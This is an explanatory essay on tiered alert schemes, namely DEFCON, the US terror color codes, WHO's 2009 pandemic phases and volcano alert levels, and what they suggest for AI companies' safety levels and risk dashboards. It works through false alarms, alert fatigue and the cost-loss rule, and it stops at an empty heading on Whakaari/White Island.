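# Tiered threat alert systems and what they teach about signaling AI danger

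## What a tiered alert is and which schemes are compared

A tiered alert is a scheme for reporting danger as one of a few ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 or green to red. Armies have graded their combat readiness since at least the First World War, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Governments and health bodies later adopted the idea for terrorism and epidemics. More recently, AI companies have written their own levels based on what their models can do, and outside groups have started to assess those companies publicly.

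Tiered alerts are attractive because they are quick to read. A terrorism warning may rest on hundreds of intelligence reports, many of them secret and some of them contradictory, and a city police chief has no way to read them all. The chief can read the word "orange" in a second, but it leaves out nearly all the detail and has to be taken on trust. Any such scheme therefore raises the questions of whether anyone acts differently when officials reduce a danger to a few levels, and whether people stop listening after enough alerts.

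### From evidence to stand-down

A tiered alert helps only if several things happen in order. Influenza is a fairly good example because the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, wrote down most of the sequence.

A tiered alert starts with evidence. For example, the International Health Regulations, which bind 194 states, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a human case of a new influenza subtype. A trigger, which is a rule or judgment, then moves the scheme from one level to another. In WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009), the trigger for Phase 4 was verified spread of a new virus from person to person at a rate that could sustain outbreaks in a community. WHO's Director-General was then responsible for announcing the level.

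After the announcement, WHO had much less control. Health ministries had to believe it and then act on it, spending money on measures that might turn out to be unnecessary. The last step is the stand-down, the lowering or ending of an alert, which is easy to forget and hard to get right. Past influenza pandemics came in waves, sometimes months apart, so WHO cautioned that an immediate "at-ease" signal after the first peak might come too early.

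*Color Bind* (2007), a study of American terrorism alerts by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, looks most closely at the step from belief to action. It argues that the central task of such a system is to get people to take costly precautions. The US federal government mostly cannot order states and private firms to take them, so it has to persuade them.

Extra guards at a chemical plant are worth the money only if they cost less than the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that an attack will hit that plant. An alert raises the plant manager's estimate of that chance, and raises it more if the manager trusts the people who issued it and if it covers only a few sites. If the same warning is spread evenly over a thousand plants, each one faces about a thousandth of the danger.

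Officials can therefore persuade the manager either by sharing what they know about the threat or by earning enough trust that their word is sufficient. Shapiro and Cohen preferred the second, partly because detailed warnings can expose intelligence sources, and partly because anyone left out of a detailed warning may relax, even though terrorists often shift to unprotected targets. They added that the precautions must work and must not cause new problems.

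### Five kinds of scheme

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is the US military's five-level alert scale, running from 5, ordinary peacetime readiness, to 1, the maximum. The Pentagon devised it in 1959 to coordinate increases in alert levels (Burr and Kimball, 2022, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*). The levels are used mainly for communication between the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officers) and the heads of its major commands, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*.

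The US color-coded terror advisory was formally called the Homeland Security Advisory System. President George W. Bush's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) created it six months after the September 11 attacks, with five colors running from green for low risk to red for severe. The Attorney General was to choose the color by judgment rather than by a numerical formula. By the time the Congressional Research Service briefed Congress in *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008), the secretary of homeland security made that decision.

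The 2009 version of WHO's pandemic phases tracked the spread of influenza. In Phase 1, no animal influenza virus was reported to infect people, and in Phase 6, a new virus was causing sustained outbreaks in at least two regions of the world. WHO planned a separate scale of mild, intermediate and severe for severity. It later adopted a different set of phases, which WHO (2013) described as an average of the situation in all countries. Since September 2025, WHO's highest alert has been the "pandemic emergency", according to a news agency report, MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025).

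In the AI schemes, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but newer models have since overtaken both. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software without help. Testers want to know the most the model can manage, so a poor result after a half-hearted attempt means very little.

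A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, prefers the term "frontier AI safety policy." Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

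A framework relies mainly on capability thresholds, which describe abilities at which the company must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues compared them with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules above 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure early on, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as in American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were the best of the three in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to depend on them. Capability is more closely tied to danger than compute is, and it is easier to test than risk.

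AI laboratory levels grew out of these frameworks. One example is the AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and "AI Safety Level" was the name for the safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the February 2026 version made substantial changes.

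An AI risk dashboard is a regularly updated public display that sums up AI capabilities, safeguards or danger in scores, colors or levels. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is similar, but it rates how leading AI companies handle safety, not how much danger the world is in. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes it with recommendations for each company.

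| Scheme | Who sets the level | Who hears it | What it measures | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON | President, secretary of defense and senior commanders | Military commanders | Readiness of US forces | The forces on alert |
| US color-coded advisory | Attorney General, later the secretary of homeland security | Federal agencies, states, firms and the public | Probability and gravity of a terrorist attack, combined | Federal agencies |
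| WHO pandemic phases (2009) | WHO's Director-General | Governments and the public | Spread of a new influenza virus | No one; a planning tool for countries |
| AI laboratory levels | The company that builds the model | Its staff, and the public through published documents | What a model can do, and the safeguards this calls for | The company, under its own policy |
| AI risk dashboards | Outside organizations | The public | AI capabilities, safeguards or danger | No one |

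### Who hears a level, and whom it binds

How an alert scheme works depends heavily on its audience. DEFCON is internal, and the people who receive a new level are under orders and have rehearsed their response, which their superiors can check. A public scheme reaches people who are busy with other things, most of whom have never read the definitions. In counterterrorism there are also reasons for secrecy, since an announcement may tip off the attackers or reveal a source. Britain for years gave its threat levels to police, government agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, as Shapiro and Cohen describe, and warned the public only when people could do something to protect themselves. The arguments for public alerts are that people have a right to know what threatens them and that a watchful public may make an attack harder to prepare.

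Some alert levels are binding, meaning that specific people must take specific actions, while others only inform people and let them decide what to do. A public scheme can be binding, as France's Plan Vigipirate is. The government announces which level is in force, and each level requires particular measures, such as extra checks at government buildings or replacing garbage bins with plastic bags.

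Bush's directive made the American color scheme binding on the executive branch and voluntary for everyone else, so an orange alert was an instruction to federal agencies but only information for a shopkeeper. Even the agencies had discretion, because each department wrote its own protective measures and the directive offered only a list of general ones that departments "should consider".

Shapiro and Cohen made a related distinction between an emergency warning, which implicitly calls on people to act, and an advisory, which only informs them. When one scheme does both, the public may ask why they should carry on as normal if the threat is serious.

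AI laboratory levels are binding in an unusual sense, since the company that must obey them also wrote them and can change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy a voluntary framework, but GovAI points out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

### False alarms, missed events and alert fatigue

A false alarm is a raised alert level that no harmful event follows, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. A missed event is a harmful event that occurs while the level is low, as when a fire starts and the smoke alarm stays silent. The false alarm ratio is the share of all alarms issued that turn out to be false. If a smoke alarm has sounded ten times and burnt toast caused nine of those, the ratio is 90 percent.

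False alarms are harder to count for terrorism than for hurricanes, because a warning can't change a hurricane's course but a terrorist cell may well put off an attack when it sees extra police. To the public, the alert then looks like a mistake. Shapiro and Cohen called this a paradox: a successful alert reduces trust unless officials can show that it succeeded, and politicians have every reason to claim success whether or not it did. Any count of "false alarms" about terrorism will therefore include an unknown number of alerts that worked.

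Alert fatigue is a weakening response to alerts as they accumulate, whatever the cause. It has at least three causes, all of which can occur in the kitchen example.

One is disbelief. After enough burnt toast, the cook hears the alarm and assumes toast. This form of fatigue is the cry-wolf effect, in which past false alarms make people believe the next alert less. There is nothing irrational about it. Shapiro and Cohen set it out with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let A be the harmful event and B the alert. Then

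Pr(A given B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) ÷ Pr(B)

where Pr(B), the overall chance of an alert, includes the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire breaks out on one evening in 10,000, and that the alarm catches 95 percent of fires. If it also sounds on one fire-free evening in 1,000, the chance that a given alarm means fire is about 9 percent. If it sounds on one fire-free evening in 100, the chance falls below 1 percent. The detector is just as good at catching fires in both cases. Only the toast has changed. Strictly, what counts is how often people think false alarms occur, and each alert with no visible result pushes that estimate up.

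Another cause is that the effort and expense of responding add up. When a smoke alarm goes off, somebody has to fetch the ladder, open the windows and calm the baby, and by the fifth time that person may stay in bed while still believing there could be a fire. Public bodies spend money and staff overtime on alerts, so a city can run out of budget even if it takes every alert seriously. Random car searches at Atlanta's airport, one of the measures the Congressional Research Service mentions, reportedly cost $180,000 a month.

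People can also habituate to a warning, which means they react to it less as it keeps repeating. An alarm with a low battery chirps once a minute, and after a week the household no longer notices, though nobody has decided the chirp is false and ignoring it saves almost no effort. People could stop noticing a threat level that stays on yellow for years in the same way, even without a single false alarm.

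The three cases look alike from outside because somebody ignores an alert in each, but they need different remedies. Proof that the alarm had been right all along would restore the trust of the cook who blames the toast, but it wouldn't help the person who is tired of the ladder or the family that has stopped noticing the chirp.

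## What the levels measure: the WHO pandemic phases in 2009

On June 11, 2009, WHO raised its pandemic alert to Phase 6, the highest level, for an influenza virus that most patients recovered from without medical care. The decision followed WHO's own rules, since the phases tracked how far a new virus had spread and this one had reached more than 70 countries. But people tend to assume that the highest alert level means the greatest danger, and much of the argument that followed was about the difference between what the phases measured and what people took them to mean.

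### Six phases of spread

WHO introduced its pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. For much of that decade the planners had in mind the bird flu H5N1, which killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. The 2009 criteria appear in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside Review Committee that examined how WHO had handled the pandemic.

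| Phase | Criterion | Estimated probability of a pandemic | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reports of an animal influenza virus infecting people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community outbreaks | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
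| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain community outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | High to certain | Carry out the national plan |
| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | Carry out the national plan |

No criterion mentions how ill people become, because WHO meant to rate severity separately once it had enough data.

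The scale also measures different things at different phases. The lower phases are largely a forecast of whether a pandemic will come, but by Phase 6 it has begun, and the phase is based on where the virus is spreading. WHO divides the world into six regions, so the move to Phase 6 depended partly on how those regions were drawn. Outbreaks in Mexico and the United States counted as one region, however many people were ill.

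### From Mexico to Phase 6

By April 6, 2009, Mexican health officials had counted 444 cases in an outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. Meanwhile, two children in southern California had fallen ill with an influenza virus that nobody could identify at first. On April 23, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that the Mexican patients and the Californian children had the same new virus, a strain of influenza A (H1N1).

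WHO's Emergency Committee, a panel of experts that advises the Director-General, met by telephone on April 25. Its members agreed that the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations. Director-General Margaret Chan declared one that day, the first ever. The committee also advised leaving the separate pandemic alert at Phase 3, the middle of its scale.

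Two days later, with cases also confirmed in Canada, Spain and Britain, Chan raised the alert to Phase 4. The planned response at that level was rapid containment, which meant surrounding the first outbreak with quarantine and antiviral drugs before the virus could spread beyond it. Planners thought they would have at most three weeks to do this. But at the meeting where it recommended Phase 4, the committee also advised that containment was no longer possible, so the planned response was already out of date when WHO announced the level.

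On April 29 there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Chan consulted three officers of the Emergency Committee, who agreed that the outbreak already met the criteria for Phase 5. She announced the move to Phase 5 that evening, telling journalists that "it really is all of humanity that is under threat during a pandemic."

WHO then stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks while the virus kept spreading. By June 9, governments had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Before WHO moved to Phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, its acting head of health security, tried to explain that the new phase would mean the virus had established itself in a second region, not that patients were getting sicker. He admitted that people would naturally expect a higher level to call for more concern.

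Chan declared Phase 6 on June 11, on the unanimous advice of the committee, and said in the same statement that the pandemic looked moderate in severity. WHO thus reported severity separately from the phase number, but it had never defined "moderate". The Review Committee found that officials used such terms both for a single patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole.

WHO also talked less once it had reached the top of the scale. When media interest peaked in May, more than 45 communications officers were answering questions at headquarters. In mid-June, WHO disbanded that team, kept three people on the job and stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic, a decision the Review Committee called ill-advised.

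The WHO ended the pandemic alert on August 10, 2010, after 14 months at Phase 6. By then laboratories had confirmed the virus in more than 214 countries and territories. Some governments thought the end came too late. The criteria were little help in choosing the date because they were based on spread, and a pandemic virus usually keeps circulating and becomes seasonal at different times in different places.

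### What Phase 6 set off

About three-quarters of countries had a pandemic plan when the virus appeared, and many had tied their plans to WHO's phases. A single global phase suited few of them. Countries the virus reached early found the declarations late, while some it reached later found them premature. Some governments with no cases at home started emergency measures because WHO had changed the phase. Britain acted on its own information and had activated its plan by April 27, when it confirmed its first infections.

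Most of the money went to vaccines. The European Medicines Agency began preparing to authorize pandemic vaccines after the move to Phase 4, according to its *2009 (H1N1) influenza pandemic*. Some governments had signed advance purchase agreements, which reserve a product before it exists, and a declaration of Phase 6 would activate some of them. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes a race among a few manufacturers after WHO's declaration, because a market had appeared immediately and agreements obliged some of them to switch to pandemic vaccine.

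Such contracts move risk from the seller to the buyer. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022), in *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic*, point out that buyers can buy too much and overpay. In 2009, European Union countries struggled to get vaccine quickly and accepted unfavorable terms, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*.

Britain's spending is the best documented. The government asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review its response, and *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* reports the result. Britain spent £1.2 billion on preparation and response, including around £1 billion on pharmaceuticals, and the pandemic killed 457 people there. Hine found that the government had not overreacted, but said the health department should have negotiated a break clause with the vaccine maker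 GlaxoSmithKline so that it could adjust its order to the need.

The first vaccines were ready in late September, about 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus. Supplies were short at first. By the time they were plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest, and trials had shown that one dose was usually enough, rather than the two planners had expected. Some governments had batches left over. Poorer countries had to wait until late February 2010 for donations to become available.

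Not all of this spending was due to the declaration of Phase 6. Governments needed to order vaccine by the middle of 2009 whatever level WHO chose, and the British total includes money spent on preparation. But the declaration linked a finding about where the virus had spread to contracts whose value depended on how ill people would get.

The disease was also more harmful than "mild" suggests. *PIPDeploy*, a paper about a vaccine-planning exercise, cites an estimate of 284,000 deaths worldwide in the first 12 months. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65, and the risk of death for working-age adults was 12 times that in a typical influenza season. The virus was often less dangerous than ordinary influenza for older people but could be much more dangerous for pregnant women.

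### The Review Committee's findings

In January 2010 WHO's board accepted Chan's proposal for a review. The review committee, led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, interviewed staff, advisers, critics and drug companies. WHO also gave the committee access to its internal documents.

The committee called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than responses. As the table shows, Phases 1 to 3 call for the same preparations, and Phases 5 and 6 call for the same plan in an affected country. The committee suggested that three phases might be enough: baseline, alert and pandemic. It also wanted WHO to separate three uses of the phases: planning ahead, describing the global situation and triggering action.

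The committee faulted WHO for not providing a consistent, measurable account of the pandemic's severity, though it accepted that one would have been hard to produce. Hospital admissions, for example, were not comparable across countries, because early in the outbreak Mexico admitted every case to slow the spread, and some countries admitted all infected pregnant women. The committee recommended measuring the severity of every influenza epidemic, including ordinary ones, so that officials could compare the next pandemic with them. It thought the definition of a pandemic should still depend only on spread, not severity.

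WHO made the confusion worse by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the pandemic was over, which it did to protect them from outside pressure. When it published the names, it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO had considered serious enough to exclude anyone. The Review Committee accepted the reason for the secrecy but thought the secrecy had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide.

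By then critics were claiming that WHO had rushed to declare Phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. The Review Committee found no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It concluded that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

That finding is not conclusive, because the committee worked for the organization it was judging, and finding no evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened. Still, the committee had access to internal papers and interviewed people on both sides of the dispute. WHO also stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks, which makes a rush to Phase 6 seem less likely. But WHO hurt its own case by taking almost five months to publish a first reply to the accusation.

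### The dispute over the word "pandemic"

Since early 2003, the top of WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as bringing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness." On May 4, 2009, five weeks before declaring Phase 6, WHO removed the phrase without noting the change. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had altered its definition so it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was serious.

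WHO replied that the phrase was a description, had never been part of the formal definition, and had been on its website only "for some months". In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011), Doshi found that the phrase had been there for more than six years. WHO said the formal definition was in its guidelines, but Doshi could not find one in the 1999, 2005 or 2009 editions. Those editions defined the phases, and WHO had declared a pandemic because the virus met the criteria for Phase 6. On this account, WHO had never had a formal definition of a pandemic, so it had not changed one.

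The Review Committee read the same three documents and also found no explicit definition, but it found that their treatment of severity had changed. The 1999 edition tied declaring a pandemic to signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 edition made severity one factor that WHO might consider when moving between some phases. Only the 2009 edition clearly separated severity from the phases.

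WHO defended its decision by saying that the criteria were clear and "hard to bend". Doshi answered that WHO had changed the criteria. The virus would not have qualified under the 2005 guidelines because it was not a new subtype of influenza. Under the 2009 guidelines, a new mixture of genes from existing viruses was enough.

The timing suggests that WHO did not rewrite the rules to fit this virus. It began the revision in November 2007 and released a draft for public comment in the autumn of 2008, months before the first known cases. The Review Committee therefore saw the change as the result of long work to make the guidelines more precise. The edit to the web page is harder to defend. Even if the new wording was more accurate, changing it without notice during an outbreak was bound to look bad, and a WHO communications officer later conceded that WHO had been at fault for confusing descriptions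 with definitions.

Doshi's other argument, which does not depend on any misconduct, is that governments keep special plans for pandemics because they expect a pandemic to be worse than seasonal influenza. If an outbreak can be called a pandemic regardless of its severity, that reason for separate plans is gone. Doshi wanted officials to match their response to the severity of the disease, and thought experts had focused too much on the catastrophe of 1918 and too little on the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

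The main difficulty with this is that governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be, and some of the early evidence was frightening. Of 899 patients in a study of Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009 advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, the midpoint of which was about five times the later estimate. A government that waited for good data on severity would have made a better choice in 2009, but in a worse pandemic it would have received its vaccine months late.

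Neither side disputes that the scale worked badly as a signal to the public. Doshi contrasts it with the five hurricane categories, in which a higher number means stronger winds and a more violent storm. Chan told the Review Committee that WHO had introduced phases to raise preparedness "without inciting undue public alarm", but that they had the opposite effect. WHO briefly considered adding a severity index before it declared Phase 6, but decided that developing one was too complex.

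### The 2013 redesign

WHO's 2013 guidance replaced the six numbered phases with four named ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. Since these are global averages, WHO advised governments to base their measures on their own national risk assessments. Countries no longer had to tie their emergency plans to the global phase, so they could hold off if they had no cases or start before WHO changed the phase if their hospitals were full.

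WHO also created a separate system for assessing severity. The method, published in 2017, rates how easily a virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people and how heavily it burdens health services, without combining the three ratings. The new approach is more accurate than the old scale but much less convenient, because a health minister who hears that the world is in the alert phase still has to find out what that means for the country's own hospitals.

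### The emergency tiers

The other alarm of April 2009, the public health emergency of international concern, has no phases. The Director-General makes a yes-or-no decision on whether an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO declared an emergency for polio in 2014 and was still extending it in 2025. It made the same declaration for Covid-19 in January 2020.

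A yes-or-no alarm is hard to misread as a measure of severity, but it gives officials no way to signal that an outbreak is worrying but not yet an emergency. At its first meeting, on January 22 and 23, 2020, the Emergency Committee on Covid-19 was divided over declaring an emergency and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later. In 2021 a committee reviewing the regulations proposed a separate notice for events that fall short of an emergency but still need an urgent response.

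When governments amended the regulations, they added a level at the top instead. On June 1, 2024, they adopted what the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes as a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency". An event must first qualify as an ordinary emergency and be a communicable disease. It must then meet four further conditions, though for the first three a high risk is enough:

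- it is spreading widely within and between several countries
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption
- it requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society

The new test is closer to what most people mean by a pandemic than Phase 6 was. The 2009 influenza might well have remained an ordinary emergency under this test, since hospitals in most countries coped. However, an official in May 2009 could have argued that the risk was high.

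The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They bind every party that did not object in time. The South Centre (2025), a policy organization of developing countries, reported that the United States formally rejected them and that a few other countries also opted out, mainly over national sovereignty. The United States had started the amendment process, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026).

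The new level came too late for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2022 and again in August 2024, and ended the second emergency on September 5, 2025, two weeks before the amendments took effect. The case has since prompted debate about whether WHO's emergency declarations come early enough. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) covers the launch of a report for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an outside group that assesses how the world handles epidemics. The October 2026 report traced both emergencies to decades of neglect. After the first declaration, wealthy countries with cases got vaccines while the Democratic Republic of Congo, at the center of the epidemic, had none. By 2023 there were signs of rising cases and a new variant, but Els Torreele, who wrote the report, said that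 nobody was really listening until the second declaration.

An intermediate level might have drawn attention to mpox in 2023, but it would not have supplied vaccine to Congolese clinics. Torreele and the panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, called instead for steady spending on local health care and on research into neglected diseases. In their view, an emergency declaration means that the effort to stop an outbreak at its source has already failed.

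### Why one number was not enough

On the 2009 scale, H5N1 fitted Phase 3 because it caused only scattered cases and small clusters, while H1N1 reached Phase 6. This ranking is correct for spread, but H5N1 was more dangerous to the people it infected.

A scale of ordered levels can only rank events in a single order. When one virus spreads further and another kills a larger share of its patients, no single ranking is right for every purpose, and somebody has to decide how to weigh spread against severity. Readers can't tell from the published level how that was decided. The US terror advisory had a similar problem because it used one color for both the probability and the gravity of an attack.

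The people who received the WHO's phase number had different decisions to make, so choosing more carefully what to combine in it would not have met all their needs. A vaccine maker needed an early forecast of spread. A hospital manager needed to know how many patients would require intensive care, and a minister in a country without cases needed to know whether to act yet or wait. One ordered scale cannot show all of them how likely a danger is, how far it has spread, how severe it is and what they should do about it.

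## When to raise the level: triggers, false alarms and missed events

Even when a scale measures only the chance of a harmful event, somebody has to decide how high that chance must be to raise the level. Evidence of danger usually comes as a series of uncertain signs, such as more gas from a volcano or a cluster of patients with an unusual fever, but the level changes all at once. Officials use these signs to estimate how likely the event is, sometimes without writing down a number, and compare the estimate with the cutoff.

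A lower cutoff means fewer missed events but more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but with the evidence it has, an agency can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule, a standard result in decision theory, gives the best place for the cutoff. It is the chemical plant manager's test for extra guards, written as a formula. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Protection is worth paying for when p × L is greater than C, or

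p > C/L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer on the slopes of a volcano can move a $40,000 herd for $2,000. C/L is 5 percent, so the farmer should move the herd once the chance of losing it is above 5 percent. A school planning a trip to the crater might lose $500 by going elsewhere, and an eruption during the trip might do $50 million of harm, so the school should cancel if the chance of an eruption is above 1 in 100,000. Evacuating the town below might cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of harm, so the residents should stay until the chance reaches 30 percent.

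A single siren can't serve all three. One that sounds at 5 percent suits the farmer but comes far too late for the school and much too early for the town. This is the best argument for several levels. The school can cancel at the lowest level, the farmer can move the herd at a middle one, and the town can wait for the highest. They don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, but they need to know roughly what probability each level stands for.

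The rule is simpler than most real decisions. C has to include all the expense and harm of protection, such as the harm to frail hospital patients during an evacuation, and estimating L often means putting a value on lives. The rule also treats a certain loss of $1 as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing $100. That is reasonable for someone who makes many small decisions, but a town that could never recover from the loss has reason to act at a lower probability.

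A problem also arises when one person pays C and another suffers L. A boat operator who cancels a trip loses the fares, while the passengers would bear most of the harm from an eruption. An operator who considers only the company's finances will therefore tend to wait too long to cancel.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Take an event that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given week, and a detector that catches 90 percent of these events but also goes off in 5 percent of quiet weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, the average results are:

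| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No event | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the detector's 585 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 15 percent chance of the event, even though the detector seems reliable. Quiet weeks outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate in quiet weeks produces more alarms than the events do.

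Even so, acting on the alarm is worthwhile whenever protection costs less than about 15 percent of the loss. Suppose protection costs $5,000 a week and the event would cost $100,000. Over the 10,000 weeks, never taking precautions would cost $10 million, and taking them every week would cost $50 million. Taking them only when the alarm sounds would cost about $2.9 million, plus $1 million in losses from the ten missed events. Following the alarm is by far the cheapest policy, even though 495 of the 585 precautions are unnecessary.

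In a week without an alarm, the chance of the event falls to about 0.1 percent. Anyone whose C/L is below that should take precautions all the time, and anyone whose C/L is above 15 percent should ignore the alarm. The detector is useful only to people in between, because only they should act differently when it sounds.

For rarer events, such as the kitchen fires in the smoke alarm example, the share of false alarms can be higher still. An agency could require stronger evidence before raising the level, but in a catastrophe L is so large that C/L may be tiny, and the cutoff should then be low. If people should act at a 2 percent chance, an alarm issued just as the chance reaches 2 percent will be false 98 times out of 100. A well-set alarm for a rare catastrophe is therefore usually false. If an agency's warnings of such a catastrophe nearly always come true, it either has exceptionally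 good evidence or is waiting too long.

If alert fatigue sets in, however, each false alarm has an extra cost and the best cutoff is somewhat higher.

### The track record of volcano alert levels

Volcanoes are a good test of these ideas because a warning can't deter an eruption. Observatories developed most of their current scales in the late 1980s and 1990s. Scientists at Pinatubo in the Philippines, for example, created a five-level scale in 1991 to help them communicate with local officials as the volcano's unrest increased.

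*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compares alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. It tracks how the level changed from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended.

| What the alert level did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not rise at all | 75 | 39% |
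| Rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Rose before the eruption, but not to high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues counted only the last two rows as appropriate, which gave a success rate of 19 percent. They called this "a disconcertingly low number".

Winson and colleagues also found that a third of all alerts were false alarms, meaning that the observatory raised the level and later lowered it without an eruption. Excluding alerts issued after an eruption had started, more than half were false alarms. They did not regard these as mistakes, because the volcanoes had been restless. Counting them as appropriate brought the share of appropriate alerts to 55 percent.

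Because 151 eruptions were missed or announced late and only five alerts were premature, Winson and colleagues thought observatories should raise levels more freely and weigh costs against benefits explicitly. They suspected that some scientists held back for fear of alarming the public or driving away tourists. The cost-loss rule supports their recommendation, at least where the first precautions are cheap. Keeping hikers off a summit for a week costs much less than evacuating a town, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

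But a lower cutoff would not have caught all the missed eruptions. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were small, and small steam explosions may give little or no warning. About 30 percent of the larger eruptions had an appropriate alert. The rate also depended on instruments. It was 14 percent at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers nearby, and 43 percent at those with three or four and better monitoring of gas and ground movement.

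Nobody knows how often a volcano became restless, received no alert and did not erupt, the case that corresponds to the box with 9,405 weeks in the earlier table. Without knowing how often this happens, it is hard to estimate how likely a restless volcano is to erupt.

### How observatories choose a level

Scientists at an observatory often consider the danger to people as well as the state of the volcano when they set an alert level. When Sinabung was sending ash 7 to 10 kilometers high in 2013, Indonesia's volcano agency did not raise the alert to the highest level, because few people on the ground were in danger. According to a personal communication cited by Winson and colleagues, it waited until a lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the risk. In the two countries that Winson and colleagues examined separately, appropriate alerts were more common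 at volcanoes with more people living nearby.

In *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level*, Fearnley (2013) used interviews from 2007 to 2009 to study how this works in practice at the five observatories that the US Geological Survey ran in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone. Fearnley described choosing a level as a negotiation over uncertainty and risk. On this view, the published definitions only partly determine the level, and two observatories with similar readings could reasonably choose different ones.

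*Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, Fearnley's 2011 doctoral thesis, studied the US Geological Survey's attempt to create a common scale for the United States. There is still no international standard, apart from color codes for aviation. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories, explains that volcanoes behave too differently for a single standard, and that populations differ in language, needs and what colors mean to them.

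Expert judgment can take all of this into account, but it is slow and hard for outsiders to check. These weaknesses mattered in New Zealand in 2019.

### Whakaari/White Island

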